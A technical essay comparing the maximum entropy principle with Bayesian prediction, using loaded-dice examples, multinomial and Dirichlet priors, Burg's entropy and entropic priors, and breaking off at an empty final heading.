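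Macke and colleagues found that the bias had largely not spoiled experiments up to 2013, because most studies used few neurons and long recordings. In one study with eight neurons, the bias would have been more than a tenth of the measured information, but the researchers had corrected for it. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) says that matching all pairs is fine for small populations but can become a problem for large ones, depending on how long the recording lasts. *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models* (2026) reports removing parameters from a protein model that had one for every pair of positions. The pruned version with the highest entropy overfitted less and was better at recognising working proteins unlike those in its training data.

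### "It was never meant for small samples"

Defenders can accept these numbers and reply that nobody should use the constraint rule on two throws. Jaynes specified a very large number of throws, and Caticha treats small-sample failures as misuse. Allahverdyan and Martirosyan note that in physics the constraints are usually known precisely, for example from the conservation of energy. Recent defences also tend to concern large samples. *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025) connects the optimality of maximum entropy with that of an ideal Bayesian classifier, but its proofs use large deviations theory, which includes Sanov's theorem and describes long sequences.

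The method does work with enough data. In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), researchers fitted a model of single neurons and pairs to 90% of a recording and tested it on the remaining 10%. The average log-likelihood differed by less than 1% between the two parts, so the model had not overfit.

Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz defend maximum entropy differently. They say that equating an expectation with a sample average changes the question to what we would get if we drew one observation at random from the sample we already have, and that maximum entropy answers this new question correctly. They are right for a coin, because the average determines how many heads there were. For a die, maximum entropy only approximates the answer, and does so poorly when the sample is as small as two throws.

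For the original question they recommend averaging over the unknown $\lambda$. In their general theory they give $\lambda$ a flat prior, as the least informative choice. But this brings the constraint rule straight back. The posterior is proportional to $e^{N[\lambda F - \ln Z(\lambda)]}$, whose derivative is

$$N\Big[F - \sum_i p_i f_i\Big]\,e^{N[\lambda F - \ln Z(\lambda)]} .$$

If $F$ lies strictly between the lowest and highest values, the posterior falls to zero at both ends, so this derivative integrates to zero. The posterior average of the expectation therefore equals the sample average exactly, for every $N$. Two throws averaging 5 again lead to an expectation of 5 for the third. The coin example instead uses a flat prior over the long-run frequency, which gives Laplace's rule and a sensible answer. Using Bayes' theorem does not prevent over-weighting the data if the prior treats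 extreme loading as at least as plausible as fairness.

The reply also leaves open how large a sample must be. Porta Mana's 2017 paper says that $N$ must be much larger than the number of possible outcomes for maximum entropy to approximate one particular Bayesian model. That condition is too strict as a general test of prediction. Twenty neurons have over a million joint patterns of firing and silence, more than many recordings have time windows. Maximum entropy also succeeded with 5 observations of 60 outcomes when the probabilities sloped. Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz compare the sample with the range of values the constraints can take, and the bias formula compares it with the number of constraints. Both are better guides when the fitted family is roughly right. But even with few constraints, the method did badly when the true probabilities came from a Dirichlet prior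 with α = 2, because the sample average added so little to what the prior already implied.

### What counts as reasonable

Much of the case against the rule relies on calling its predictions unreasonable. Porta Mana acknowledges that the conclusions are partly "of taste" and that the first reactions to the numbers were almost instinctive. On reflection, Porta Mana traces those reactions to background knowledge about dice. It is very hard to make a normally numbered die, or to master a way of throwing one, that gives the sides very unequal probabilities. If one side of the "die" turned out to be twice as long as the others, Porta Mana would complain of having been given false information.

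However, it is easy to make a die with the same number of spots on several faces. Porta Mana therefore says that neither the Dirichlet nor the multinomial prior represents this knowledge exactly. A better prior would combine a sharp peak around the even distribution with some probability for dice that lack certain numbers.

This may explain why Porta Mana's preferences shift as more sixes are observed. After six sixes, Porta Mana favours the multinomial prior with L = 50, which gives another six a probability of 24.8%. After twelve, the same prior gives only 30.7%, and Porta Mana prefers much weaker priors that respond more strongly to the data.

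A combined prior produces such a shift by itself. Suppose we use the Dirichlet prior with α = 50 for ordinary dice, but allow one chance in a million that the die has a six on every face. An ordinary die has a probability of about 1 in 37,000 of landing on six six times in a row, so after seeing this we give the trick die a probability of only 3.5%, and another six a probability of 21%. Twelve sixes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 800 million with an ordinary die, so after seeing them we are almost certain that it is the trick die, and we give another six a probability of 99.9%.

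No single α gives both answers. The weight an average deserves depends on the sample size and on which explanations someone considers possible. In a problem about the energy of a physical system, Porta Mana would probably use a different model.

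## Which prior would make a Bayesian give the same answer?

No prior reproduces maximum entropy exactly, and a single throw is enough to prove it. After one five, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 47.8%, but after one six it gives a five a probability of zero. In an exchangeable model, five-six and six-five must be equally probable. If $P(5)$ and $P(6)$ are the probabilities before any throws, this requires

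$$P(5) \times 0.478 = P(6) \times 0 ,$$

so $P(5)$ is zero. Anyone who makes both predictions must have thought a five impossible from the start.

Porta Mana's 2017 paper describes two Bayesian models whose predictions for a new throw approach the maximum-entropy distribution when the sample is large. One uses a particular prior over the die's long-run frequencies, and the other assumes that the average of the old throws contains everything in them that is relevant to the new one.

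### The exact prediction

Take any exchangeable model, with a prior $p(q)$ over the long-run frequencies $q$, and suppose we hear that $N$ throws averaged $a$. For a die with known long-run frequencies, the probability of this report is the sum of the probabilities of all the records that fit it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{f:\;\sum_i i f_i = a} \frac{N!}{\prod_i (N f_i)!}\, \prod_i q_i^{N f_i} .$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of face $i$ in a possible record, and the fraction counts the orders in which the throws could have come. Bayes' theorem then gives the prediction for a new throw:

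$$P(\text{new} = k \mid a) = \frac{\int q_k\, P(a \mid q)\, p(q)\, dq}{\int P(a \mid q)\, p(q)\, dq} .$$

This formula is exact for every sample size, number of outcomes and prior. For two throws that averaged 5, $P(a \mid q)$ is $q_5^2 + 2 q_4 q_6$, the probability of throwing five-five, four-six or six-four. The expectation of the new throw need not equal 5.

### The multinomial prior

To approximate maximum entropy, Porta Mana chooses the multinomial prior,

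$$p(q) \propto \frac{L!}{\prod_i (L q_i)!}, \qquad L \ge 1 ,$$

where the gamma function extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The expression is the one that counts sequences of throws, with $L$ in place of $N$. It therefore weights each set of long-run frequencies by the number of ways in which $L$ throws could have produced it. An extra factor of $\prod_i r_i^{L q_i}$ allows for an uneven reference distribution $r$.

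When $L$ is large, the prior is roughly proportional to $e^{L H(q)}$. With $L = 50$, the density at the even distribution is hundreds of millions of times the density at the maximum-entropy distribution with an expectation of 5.

We can now put the prior and the data together. Applying the same approximation to the number of possible records, we find that each combination of a record $f$ and long-run frequencies $q$ has a weight of roughly

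$$\exp\big[-N\,D(f\|q) - L\,D(q\|r)\big] ,$$

where $r$ is the even distribution and $f$ must average $a$. The term with $N$ penalises long-run frequencies that make the record improbable. The term with $L$ penalises long-run frequencies that are far from even.

Suppose $N$ is much larger than $L$. The penalty for disagreeing with the record then dominates, so $q$ must almost equal $f$, and its expectation must almost equal $a$. Many distributions have that expectation, and only the prior distinguishes between them, through the remaining weight $e^{-L D(q\|r)}$. If $L$ is also large, nearly all of this weight is close to whichever of these distributions has the smallest relative entropy to $r$. That distribution also has the greatest entropy, so it is the maximum-entropy prediction.

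If $L$ is much larger than $N$, the prior keeps $q$ almost even, so the prediction is about 1/6 for every face, whatever the average was.

If $N$ and $L$ are both large and comparable in size, the prediction is a compromise. It is the $q$ that makes the total penalty smallest when paired with the most suitable record. For an average of 5, solving for it numerically gives:

| Number of throws | Expectation | Probability of a six |
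|---|---|---|
| Far below $L$ | 3.50 | 16.7% |
| $L/10$ | 3.63 | 19% |
| $L$ | 4.25 | 32% |
| $10L$ | 4.90 | 46% |
| Far above $L$ | 5.00 | 47.8% |

The maximum-entropy result therefore needs $N$, $L$ and $N/L$ all to be large. Equation 15 of the paper misprints the last condition as $L/N$ large, but the surrounding text and the later explanation require $N/L$. A large $L/N$ would describe the case in which the data are almost ignored.

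Porta Mana avoids describing these results as limits, because a limit suggests a sequence of ever larger samples. A real problem has one fixed value of $N$, and the user has to check whether the error at that value matters.

The derivation also requires $N$ to be much larger than the number of outcomes, $m$, because it treats the possible frequencies as continuous. Two throws of a die can produce only 21 different sets of frequencies, each with at least four faces missing, while twelve throws can produce 6,188. In addition, $L$ must be large compared with $m$ for the prior to single out one distribution.

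The full Bayesian calculation can also handle some reports that maximum entropy cannot. Suppose someone remembers that a very long series of throws averaged either 2 or 5, but not which. Two distributions then tie for the greatest entropy, one with an average of 2 and the other with an average of 5, and maximum entropy gives no way to choose between them. The Bayesian prediction is an equal mixture of the two. It gives a six a probability of 25% and has an expectation of 3.5, which is neither of the remembered averages.

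### What L means in practice

For nearly fair dice, $L$ works much like a number of imaginary throws that averaged 3.5. Under the prior, the expectations of different dice vary around 3.5 with a variance of about $\sigma^2/L$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single throw. The average of $N$ throws varies around a die's own expectation with a variance of about $\sigma^2/N$. Combining these in the usual way gives the sample average a weight of roughly

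$$\frac{N}{N+L} .$$

With $L = 50$, twelve throws that averaged 5 get a weight of 12/62, so the expectation is 3.79, which agrees with the exact calculation in Porta Mana's 2009 dice tables. In the Dirichlet prior, $m\alpha$ has the same role as $L$.

Choosing a value of $L$ therefore means making an assumption about how much dice differ. With $L = 50$, their expectations typically differ from 3.5 by about 0.24 spots. If the typical difference is only 0.1 spots, $L$ should be about 300. Porta Mana would use 50 or slightly more for an unfamiliar die, and a higher value after inspecting the die and the throwing technique and finding nothing wrong.

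We can also use these values to estimate when the constraint rule becomes reasonable. With $L = 50$, it takes about 500 throws averaging 5 to bring the expectation within 0.1 spots of the average. With $L = 300$, it takes about 3,000.

A small $L$ would let the data take over sooner, but the prior would then be too weak to pick out the maximum-entropy distribution. For a very large number of throws averaging 5, Porta Mana's tables give a six these probabilities:

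| $L$ | Probability of a six |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% |
| 5 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 48.0% |
| Very large, but far below $N$ | 47.8% |

Maximum entropy therefore suits someone who firmly believed the die was close to fair and then saw far more throws than were needed to overturn that belief, so it doesn't suit anyone who has seen only two.

*Single Molecule Data Analysis*, a 2016 introduction, presents maximum entropy as Bayesian inference with a suitable prior. It treats the entropy as the logarithm of a prior and the constraints as the logarithm of a likelihood, so maximising entropy finds the peak of a posterior. But a Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, and the average is close to the peak only if the posterior is narrow.

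Foley and Scharfenaker call maximum entropy a special case of Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high entropy. Their basic prior is $e^{H(q)}$, with no large factor multiplying the entropy. For a die, this prior is only six times as dense at the even distribution as at one that puts all the probability on a single face. They recover the maximum-entropy answer by assuming that the prior is sharply peaked once they add their constraints. They connect this assumption with systems close to statistical equilibrium, which is a reasonable description of a gas but not obviously of a die.

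### Assuming that the average is enough

The second model does not need a large $L$. It starts from the assumption that, for every $N$, the average of the old throws is all we need to know about them to predict a new one. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. A theorem from the mid-1930s, named after Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, shows that the assumption forces an exponential family. If no face is favoured at the outset, the probability of a sequence of throws must have the form

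$$P(k_1, \dots, k_N) = \int \left[\prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\lambda k_n}}{Z(\lambda)}\right] p(\lambda)\, d\lambda .$$

The average is sufficient here because the product in brackets depends on the data only through the total, as in Van Campenhout and Cover's proof. The theorem proves the harder converse, that sufficiency implies the exponential form. It does not determine the prior $p(\lambda)$.

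Unlike the multinomial prior, which allows every possible set of long-run frequencies, this model allows only those on a single curve. The curve runs from a die that nearly always lands on one to a die that nearly always lands on six. The only point on it with an expectation of 5 is the maximum-entropy distribution. As $N$ grows, the posterior for $\lambda$ concentrates around that point unless the prior rules it out. Caticha recommends this combination of entropy and Bayes' theorem.

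The drawback is that nothing else about the old throws can affect the prediction. Suppose a million throws averaged 5, so the model gives a six a probability of 47.8%. If we then learn that the squares of those throws averaged exactly 25, every throw must have been a five. But the total number of spots is the same as before, so the model still gives a six a probability of 47.8% on the next throw.

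The exchangeable model with the multinomial prior does change its prediction. With $L = 50$, it now puts the probability of a five above 99.99%, close to the certainty that maximum entropy gives with both constraints.

Porta Mana prefers the exchangeable model for this reason. People who use maximum entropy expect to add constraints as they learn more, as Jaynes did with the shape of Wolf's die. Someone using the sufficiency model could switch to a larger family that includes the average square, but Porta Mana says "that would be cheating", since they originally assumed that no other quantity mattered.

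The argument is convincing as an account of how people use the method, but it does not show that the sufficiency model is always worse. Where physical theory implies that only energy is relevant, ignoring everything else is correct. A Bayesian who is unsure can also divide the prior between several families from the start. Learning the average square would then shift belief towards a family that includes it, without cheating, though the average alone would no longer be sufficient.

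The two models also give different answers when the report gives only a range for the average. If a very large number of throws averaged between 4.5 and 5.5, the multinomial prior, with $L$ large but far below $N$, gives the same distribution as maximum entropy, with an expectation of 4.5. The sufficiency model mixes the maximum-entropy distributions for all the averages in the range, weighted by the prior for $\lambda$, so it gives a six a higher probability.

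### Burg's entropy

Replacing the multinomial prior with a Dirichlet prior shows how much the maximum-entropy result depends on the choice. We can rewrite the Dirichlet density as an exponential:

$$\prod_i q_i^{\alpha-1} = \exp\Big[(\alpha-1)\sum_i \ln q_i\Big] .$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is large and $N$ is much larger. The data again restrict the long-run frequencies to those with an expectation of 5, but among these the prior now favours the distribution with the greatest $\sum_i \ln p_i$. This quantity is called Burg's entropy, after J. P. Burg, who used it to analyse signals.

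To find the distribution, we set the derivatives to zero, with one multiplier for the total probability and one for the expectation. This gives

$$\frac{1}{p_i} = \mu + \nu i .$$

If we multiply both sides by $p_i$ and add up the six faces, the left side is 6 and the right side is $\mu + 5\nu$, which is also $1/p_5$. The probability of a five is therefore exactly 1/6, as it is for a fair die. Solving for the remaining constant gives

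$$p_i = \frac{1}{6 + 4.245\,(5-i)} .$$

The table compares the predictions for a new throw after a very large number of throws that averaged 5. The figures are from Porta Mana's 2009 study.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large $L$ (Shannon's entropy) | 2.1% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 47.8% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 54.3% |
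| Dirichlet, large α (Burg's entropy) | 4.4% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 16.7% | 57.0% |

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so Burg's entropy gives more probability to a one and a two. The probability of a six must then also be higher to keep the expectation at 5.

More throws would not make these predictions agree. A die's long-run frequencies can vary in five independent ways, and even a precisely known average fixes only one of them, so the other four depend on the prior. If we had the count for each face, enough throws would determine all five, and every prior in the table would lead to nearly the same prediction.

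A Bayesian who starts near the even distribution and sees a large sample therefore won't necessarily give the maximum-entropy answer. The multinomial prior and the strong Dirichlet prior both start there, but the multinomial prior leads to the smallest $D(p\|r)$ and the strong Dirichlet prior to the smallest $D(r\|p)$, which differ only in the order of the two distributions.

### Monkeys and kangaroos

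Jaynes considered how to choose between such priors in "Monkeys, Kangaroos and N", which he published in 1986 and later revised. Porta Mana writes that one can infer the link between maximum entropy and exchangeable models from the paper's analysis, and also cites it for the Burg result.

*monkeys and multiplicity* (2013), a blog post, illustrates the multinomial prior with a monkey that scatters $L$ pebbles among buckets. The share of pebbles in each bucket becomes a probability, so a die needs six buckets. If every pebble is equally likely to land in each bucket, the probability of a given set of shares is proportional to the number of ways it can arise. Very uneven shares are common with five pebbles but almost never occur with 5,000.

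The pebble picture explains the formula but is a weak justification for it. Dice aren't made by scattering pebbles, and the picture doesn't specify how many pebbles to use.

The kangaroo example provides a better argument. Suppose a very large survey finds that a third of kangaroos are left-handed and a third drink Foster's beer, but doesn't report what share are left-handed Foster's drinkers. That share could be anything from zero to a third. In slides for a physics course, BenZvi compares those two extremes with the case in which the traits are unrelated, where the share is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

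Maximum entropy gives 1/9. To compare the other priors, let $t$ be the unknown share, so that the four combinations of traits have shares of $t$, $1/3 - t$, $1/3 - t$ and $1/3 + t$. Maximising the sum of their logarithms gives $t \approx 0.130$. With the flat prior, all values of $t$ from 0 to 1/3 are equally probable, so the prediction is the midpoint, 1/6.

| Prior | Share with both traits | Foster's drinkers among the left-handed | Foster's drinkers among the right-handed |
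|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial, large $L$ | 11.1% | 33% | 33% |
| Dirichlet, large α | 13.0% | 39% | 30% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 16.7% | 50% | 25% |

Under the flat prior, left-handed kangaroos are twice as likely as right-handed ones to drink Foster's, although the survey contained no evidence that handedness and drinking are connected. Most people would find this odd, and it is a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy for problems with separate traits.

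However, any prior that depends only on entropy, rises with it and is sharply enough peaked would also give 1/9, so the example does not favor the multinomial prior over these others. The multinomial prior gives 1/9 only when $L$ is large, because with $L = 1$ it is nearly flat. The argument is also weaker for a die, since the faces are not combinations of separate traits. Someone who believes that handedness and beer are unrelated could use a prior that makes them independent.

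### Entropic priors

Several researchers have tried to derive a prior of this kind from a general principle. In *Maximum entropy, fluctuations and priors*, Caticha credits the physicist John Skilling with naming the "entropic prior" and first deriving it, for discrete distributions. Carlos Rodriguez extended the idea to continuous distributions.

The derivation by Rodriguez, in *Entropic Priors for Discrete Probabilistic Networks and for Mixtures of Gaussians Models*, starts with $L$ imaginary observations. Two probability assignments cover both these observations and the unknown frequencies $q$. In one, $q$ has the prior $p(q)$ and the observations depend on it in the usual way. In the other, the observations have fixed probabilities $r$, so they reveal nothing about $q$. Rodriguez chooses the prior that makes the first assignment as hard as possible to distinguish from the second, as measured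 by the relative entropy between them:

$$L \int p(q)\, D(q\|r)\, dq + \int p(q) \ln\frac{p(q)}{v(q)}\, dq + \text{constant} .$$

The function $v(q)$ measures how densely distinguishable distributions are packed around $q$. For a die it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_6}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(q)$ to zero gives

$$p(q) \propto v(q)\, e^{-L\,D(q\|r)} .$$

This is very close to the multinomial prior, which has the same square-root factor under a more accurate version of Stirling's approximation, as long as every $L q_i$ is large. Rodriguez's principle therefore leads to a prior of roughly the right shape.

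Rodriguez describes the result as the prior that is most ignorant about the data. "Ignorant" is a strange word for it when $L$ is large, because the prior then makes it almost certain that the die has the frequencies $r$. Someone with such a prior learns little about $q$ from observations, but only because they believe they already know it.

The principle does not supply $L$ or $r$ either. Rodriguez reports that a fixed $L$ of about 1 performed well in simulations when $r$ was estimated from the data. But the multinomial prior needs a much larger $L$ to reproduce maximum entropy. Another suggestion is to treat $L$ and $r$ as unknown and give them an entropic prior, but that prior has its own parameters, which also need a prior, and so on.

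Caticha and Preuss, in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Data Analysis*, find that a straightforward use of maximum entropy ties $L$ to the actual sample size. For an experiment with $N$ repetitions, it leads to a prior proportional to $v(q)\,e^{N H(q)}$. They call this "clearly wrong", because the prior would have to change whenever someone collected more data.

They add that the data would become irrelevant as $N$ grew. This is slightly overstated, because the evidence in the data grows at the same rate as the prior, so we are always in the row of the earlier table where $N$ equals $L$. After a long series of throws averaging 5, we would expect about 4.25, and more throws with the same average would not raise that expectation. The prior is still unacceptable, because no number of throws would convince us that a die averages 5, even if it really did.

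Caticha and Preuss trace the problem to a missing piece of information. If we repeat an experiment and discard the second result, we are in the same position as if we had run it once, so the prior must be the same for every $N$. They enforce this requirement with a constraint on the expected entropy. The constraint's multiplier cancels $N$ and leaves a constant, which is $L$ again. They then maximise entropy once more to get a prior for $L$. They stop there because, they argue, $L$ is related to the data only through $q$.

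This second prior does not favour the large values that the maximum-entropy result depends on. In their worked example, where measurements follow a bell curve, it gives no probability to values of 1 or more once they remove the outer limits on the curve's width. If we apply their formula to a die, the density falls roughly as $L^{-7/2}$ when $L$ is large, so doubling $L$ divides the density by about eleven.

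Researchers still use priors of this type. For example, *Bayesian Inference for Confounding Variables and Limited Information* (2025) builds a prior around a constrained maximum-entropy distribution when theory or experiment supplies constraints. Even given the derivations, whether such a prior is appropriate depends on the problem.

Porta Mana could not find a simple assumption that leads to the multinomial prior the way Johnson's assumption leads to the Dirichlet prior. We can check Johnson's assumption against what we believe about a die, but we have no comparable test for the multinomial prior. Porta Mana therefore declines to call the 2017 result a derivation of maximum entropy, and concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all". We don't get our premises from logic, and Porta Mana asks why we should get our initial probabilities from probability theory.

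For dice, though, experiment could also guide the choice. Someone could throw a few hundred dice many thousands of times each and record how often every face came up. The spread of their averages around 3.5 would give an estimate of $L$. The full counts would also show whether real dice vary as the multinomial prior describes.

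## Is maximum entropy right when the average is known exactly?

The objection about small samples doesn't apply when there are enough throws. Someone who has thrown a die a billion times knows its long-run average very precisely, and the expectation for the next throw should equal that average. But many distributions have the same expectation, and maximum entropy and Bayes' theorem can still lead to different distributions.

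Suppose we know that a three-sided die, which shows a one, a two or a three, has a long-run average of exactly 2.5. This fact about the die tells us more than an expectation of 2.5 for the next throw would. For example, someone may think that a die either always shows a two or always shows a three, with a probability of 1/2 for each. Their expectation for the next throw is 2.5, but the die's long-run average would be either 2 or 3.

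### A three-sided die that averages 2.5

The long-run frequencies must satisfy two equations:

$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 1, \qquad q_1 + 2q_2 + 3q_3 = 2.5 .$$

Subtracting twice the first from the second gives $q_3 - q_1 = 0.5$, so every die that fits has frequencies

$$\big(q_1,\;\; 0.5 - 2q_1,\;\; 0.5 + q_1\big), \qquad 0 \le q_1 \le 0.25 .$$

These dice form a straight line. The die at one end shows 50% twos and 50% threes, and the die at the other end shows 25% ones and 75% threes.

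Under a flat prior, all sets of long-run frequencies are equally probable, and those on the line remain equally probable after we learn the average. (Strictly, we take the dice whose averages lie in a narrow band around 2.5, then let the band shrink.) The Bayesian prediction is therefore the midpoint of the line, (0.125, 0.25, 0.625).

Maximum entropy makes each face $x$ times as probable as the face below it, so the probabilities are proportional to 1, $x$ and $x^2$. The expectation is 2.5 when

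$$\frac{1 + 2x + 3x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 2.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x^2 - x - 3 = 0 .$$

The positive solution is $x = (1+\sqrt{13})/2$, about 2.303, which gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

Both predictions have an expectation of exactly 2.5, so neither gives the average more weight than the other. They differ because maximum entropy picks the most even distribution on the line, while the Bayesian averages over the whole line. The entropy is 0.693 at the end without ones and 0.562 at the end without twos, and it peaks slightly closer to the end without ones. The multinomial prior with a large $L$ would move the Bayesian prediction to that peak, because it puts most of its weight on the highest-entropy dice on the line.

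The choice between the two predictions hardly matters for this die, because it would typically take about 3,000 throws to favour one over the other by 20 to 1.

### MacKay's "silly answers"

In his 2003 textbook, which relates maximum entropy to maximum likelihood, MacKay warns that using maximum entropy to infer the probabilities of a die "can give silly answers". He states the mean as known in his example, so more throws would not resolve the objection, though later writers have cited it as one about small samples.

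Whether the answer is silly depends on what else we know. Suppose the usual way to rig a three-sided die is to leave off the one, so that it shows twos and threes equally often and averages 2.5. Someone who knows this and learns that a die averages 2.5 should think a one very unlikely, but maximum entropy gives it a probability of 11.6%. The flat prior does no better, at 12.5%, but Bayes' theorem also lets us use a prior that accounts for the trick.

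### Frieden's answers to Jaynes's die

Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, applied Bayesian estimation to Jaynes's die problem and gave two solutions. One is the most probable set of long-run frequencies given the reported average, and the other is the posterior mean, which averages over all possible sets of frequencies. According to Frieden, both differ radically from the maximum-entropy answer and are much more probable than it.

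"More probable" depends on the prior. With the multinomial prior and a large $L$, the maximum-entropy distribution is itself very nearly the most probable of all those with the reported average. With a flat prior and an exactly known average, all the dice that fit are equally probable, so only the posterior mean gives a definite answer. For a six-sided die, it compares with maximum entropy as follows:

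| Known average | Method | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Flat prior | 6.2% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 26.1% | 34.2% |
| 4.5 | Maximum entropy | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| 3.5 | Flat prior | 14.1% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 14.1% |
| 3.5 | Maximum entropy | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

For Jaynes's average of 4.5, the two methods never differ by more than about two percentage points, so a flat prior and an exact average are not enough to produce a radical departure.

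The two Bayesian solutions also serve different purposes. The posterior mean gives the probabilities for the next throw and has the smallest expected squared error, whereas the most probable die is only a single candidate. In *Comment on "Dice, entropy, and likelihood"*, Musicus (1986) reinterpreted Frieden's results to better explain how these two estimates and maximum entropy are related.

### An average that looks fair

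For a three-sided die, the disagreement is much larger when the average is 2, the expected value for a fair die, than when it is 2.5. *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (Neapolitan and Jiang, 2014) describes a three-sided die from a novelty shop. A friend throws it many times and tells us only that the average was 2.

The uniform distribution has an expectation of 2, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. Neapolitan and Jiang instead treat all distributions with an expectation of 2 as equally probable. These have the form $(t,\, 1-2t,\, t)$, with $t$ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The average value of $t$ is 0.25, so the prediction is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

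They find this intuitively appealing because the long-run frequency of twos could be as high as 1, while the other two frequencies can't exceed 0.5. A better explanation is that the reported average is evidence about the frequencies. Under a flat prior, the die might have shown mostly ones, mostly twos or mostly threes. An average of 2 rules out mostly ones and mostly threes, but still allows almost all twos. The report doesn't change the maximum-entropy prediction, which already had an average of 2.

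How strong this effect is depends on the prior. With a Dirichlet prior, the density along the line is proportional to

$$t^{2(\alpha-1)}\,(1-2t)^{\alpha-1} ,$$

and averaging over it gives

$$P(\text{two}) = \frac{\alpha}{3\alpha - 1} \qquad \text{for } \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

| α | Probability of a two |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 35.7% |
| 50 | 33.6% |

As α falls towards 1/2, a two becomes almost certain. The prior puts more weight on very lopsided dice, and the only very lopsided die that averages 2 is one that nearly always shows a two.

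Neapolitan and Jiang reach a similar conclusion about background knowledge. They consider maximum entropy reasonable if the die came from a shop known for fair gambling equipment, but they prefer their own answer for the novelty die. They suggest α = 50 for a normal die from a reputable shop and α = 1 for the novelty die. By the formula above, the probability of rolling a two is 33.6% with α = 50 and 50% with α = 1.

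Their own Bayesian calculation is flawed, though, because they allow any Dirichlet prior but then assume that all possible counts with an average of 2 are equally probable. A Dirichlet prior makes all counts equally probable only when α = 1 for every face. Under their assumption, the probability of a two approaches 1/2 as the number of throws grows, whatever the prior. With α = 50, the assumption contradicts the prior and would wrongly give 1/2 even for the die from the reputable shop.

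The advice about reputable shops also works better for an average of 2 than for other averages. If the die averages 2.5, the Dirichlet prior with α = 50 gives (0.137, 0.226, 0.637), which is further from the maximum-entropy answer than the flat prior's prediction is. Believing strongly that dice are nearly fair leads to maximum entropy at an average of 2 because a fair die has that average. A die that averages 2.5 can't be fair, so the result depends on which kinds of unfair dice the prior favours.

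### A fair die in a novelty shop

A flat prior also gives zero probability to a die that is exactly fair. Even in a novelty shop, some dice are probably ordinary, and this makes a big difference to the example.

Suppose we give the die a 10% chance of being fair and spread the other 90% evenly over all sets of long-run frequencies. The friend then reports an average within 0.01 of 2, after enough throws to make that precision meaningful. A fair die was almost certain to produce this report. Under the flat prior, only about 2% of dice have averages so close to 2. The report therefore makes a fair die about 50 times more probable relative to the alternatives, and raises its probability from 10% to about 85%. The probability of a two is then

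$$0.85 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.36 .$$

This is much closer to maximum entropy's 1/3 than to 1/2. The novelty-shop answer applies only to someone who has no reason to think the die fair and gives exact fairness no special weight, and few people who have handled dice are in that position.

### The reply from information theory

In *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Miller and Soleimani (2015) defend the original answer. They argue that, for the novelty die, maximum entropy has a stronger objective basis than the alternative because it rests on results from information theory. They also raise technical concerns about the Bayesian analysis.

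The best-known results of this kind count sequences. Neapolitan and Jiang themselves find Jaynes's version persuasive when the average comes from repeated throws. To see where the two sides part, consider six throws of the three-sided die with an average of 2. There are 141 possible sequences, with four possible sets of counts:

| Ones, twos, threes | Sequences | Probability if all sequences are equally probable | Probability if all counts are equally probable |
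|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 1, 4, 1 | 30 | 21.3% | 25% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 90 | 63.8% | 25% |
| 3, 0, 3 | 20 | 14.2% | 25% |

If all the sequences are equally probable, a given old throw was a two with probability 36.2%, which approaches 1/3 as the number of throws grows. If all the counts are equally probable, the probability is 50% for any even number of throws. Neapolitan and Jiang think it less presumptuous to spread belief evenly over the counts, while someone who relies on the counting argument spreads it evenly over the sequences.

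The counting theorem is correct, but treating all sequences as equally probable amounts to being certain that the die is fair. Using the theorem to defend maximum entropy for a die that might be loaded therefore assumes away the main uncertainty.

The alternative, spreading belief evenly over long-run frequencies, isn't neutral either, because there are other ways to treat the faces alike. Changing α from 1 to 2 favours no face, but it lowers the probability of a two from 50% to 40%. Mohammad-Djafari, in *Yet Another Analysis of Dice Problems*, points out that setting all the long-run frequencies equal and putting a uniform prior over them are mathematically different ways to express the hypothesis that a die is not loaded. Both give each face of a three-sided die a probability of 1/3 on the first throw, so they are easy to confuse before any data are observed.

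Neither side can show that it starts without assumptions. For an actual die, the better answer is the one whose assumptions match how people make and sell dice. By that standard, maximum entropy does well when the average is 2, mostly because fair dice are common.

### Assuming the right family

Only one die in the exponential family has the known average. A Bayesian who assumes that the long-run frequencies belong to that family therefore reaches the maximum-entropy answer exactly, without needing a strong preference for even dice.

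Caticha uses a three-sided die to show that this is a substantial assumption. Suppose we make it but don't know the average, so we combine the maximum-entropy distributions for all possible averages, weighting each by the probability of that average. The probability of a two is then below 1/3 unless we are certain the average is 2. If every average from 1 to 3 is equally probable, it is 23.6%. Caticha describes this as knowing that the die is biased against twos without knowing by how much, which is different from knowing nothing about the die.

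The bias depends on how the faces are numbered. If we renumbered face 1 as 2, face 2 as 3 and face 3 as 1, the same procedure would instead lower the probability of the face that was originally 1. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to prefer either numbering, and Caticha recommends 1/3 for each face. The family is appropriate only if we have reason to think that the average number of spots, under the numbering we use, captures how the die is loaded.

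### What the average leaves open

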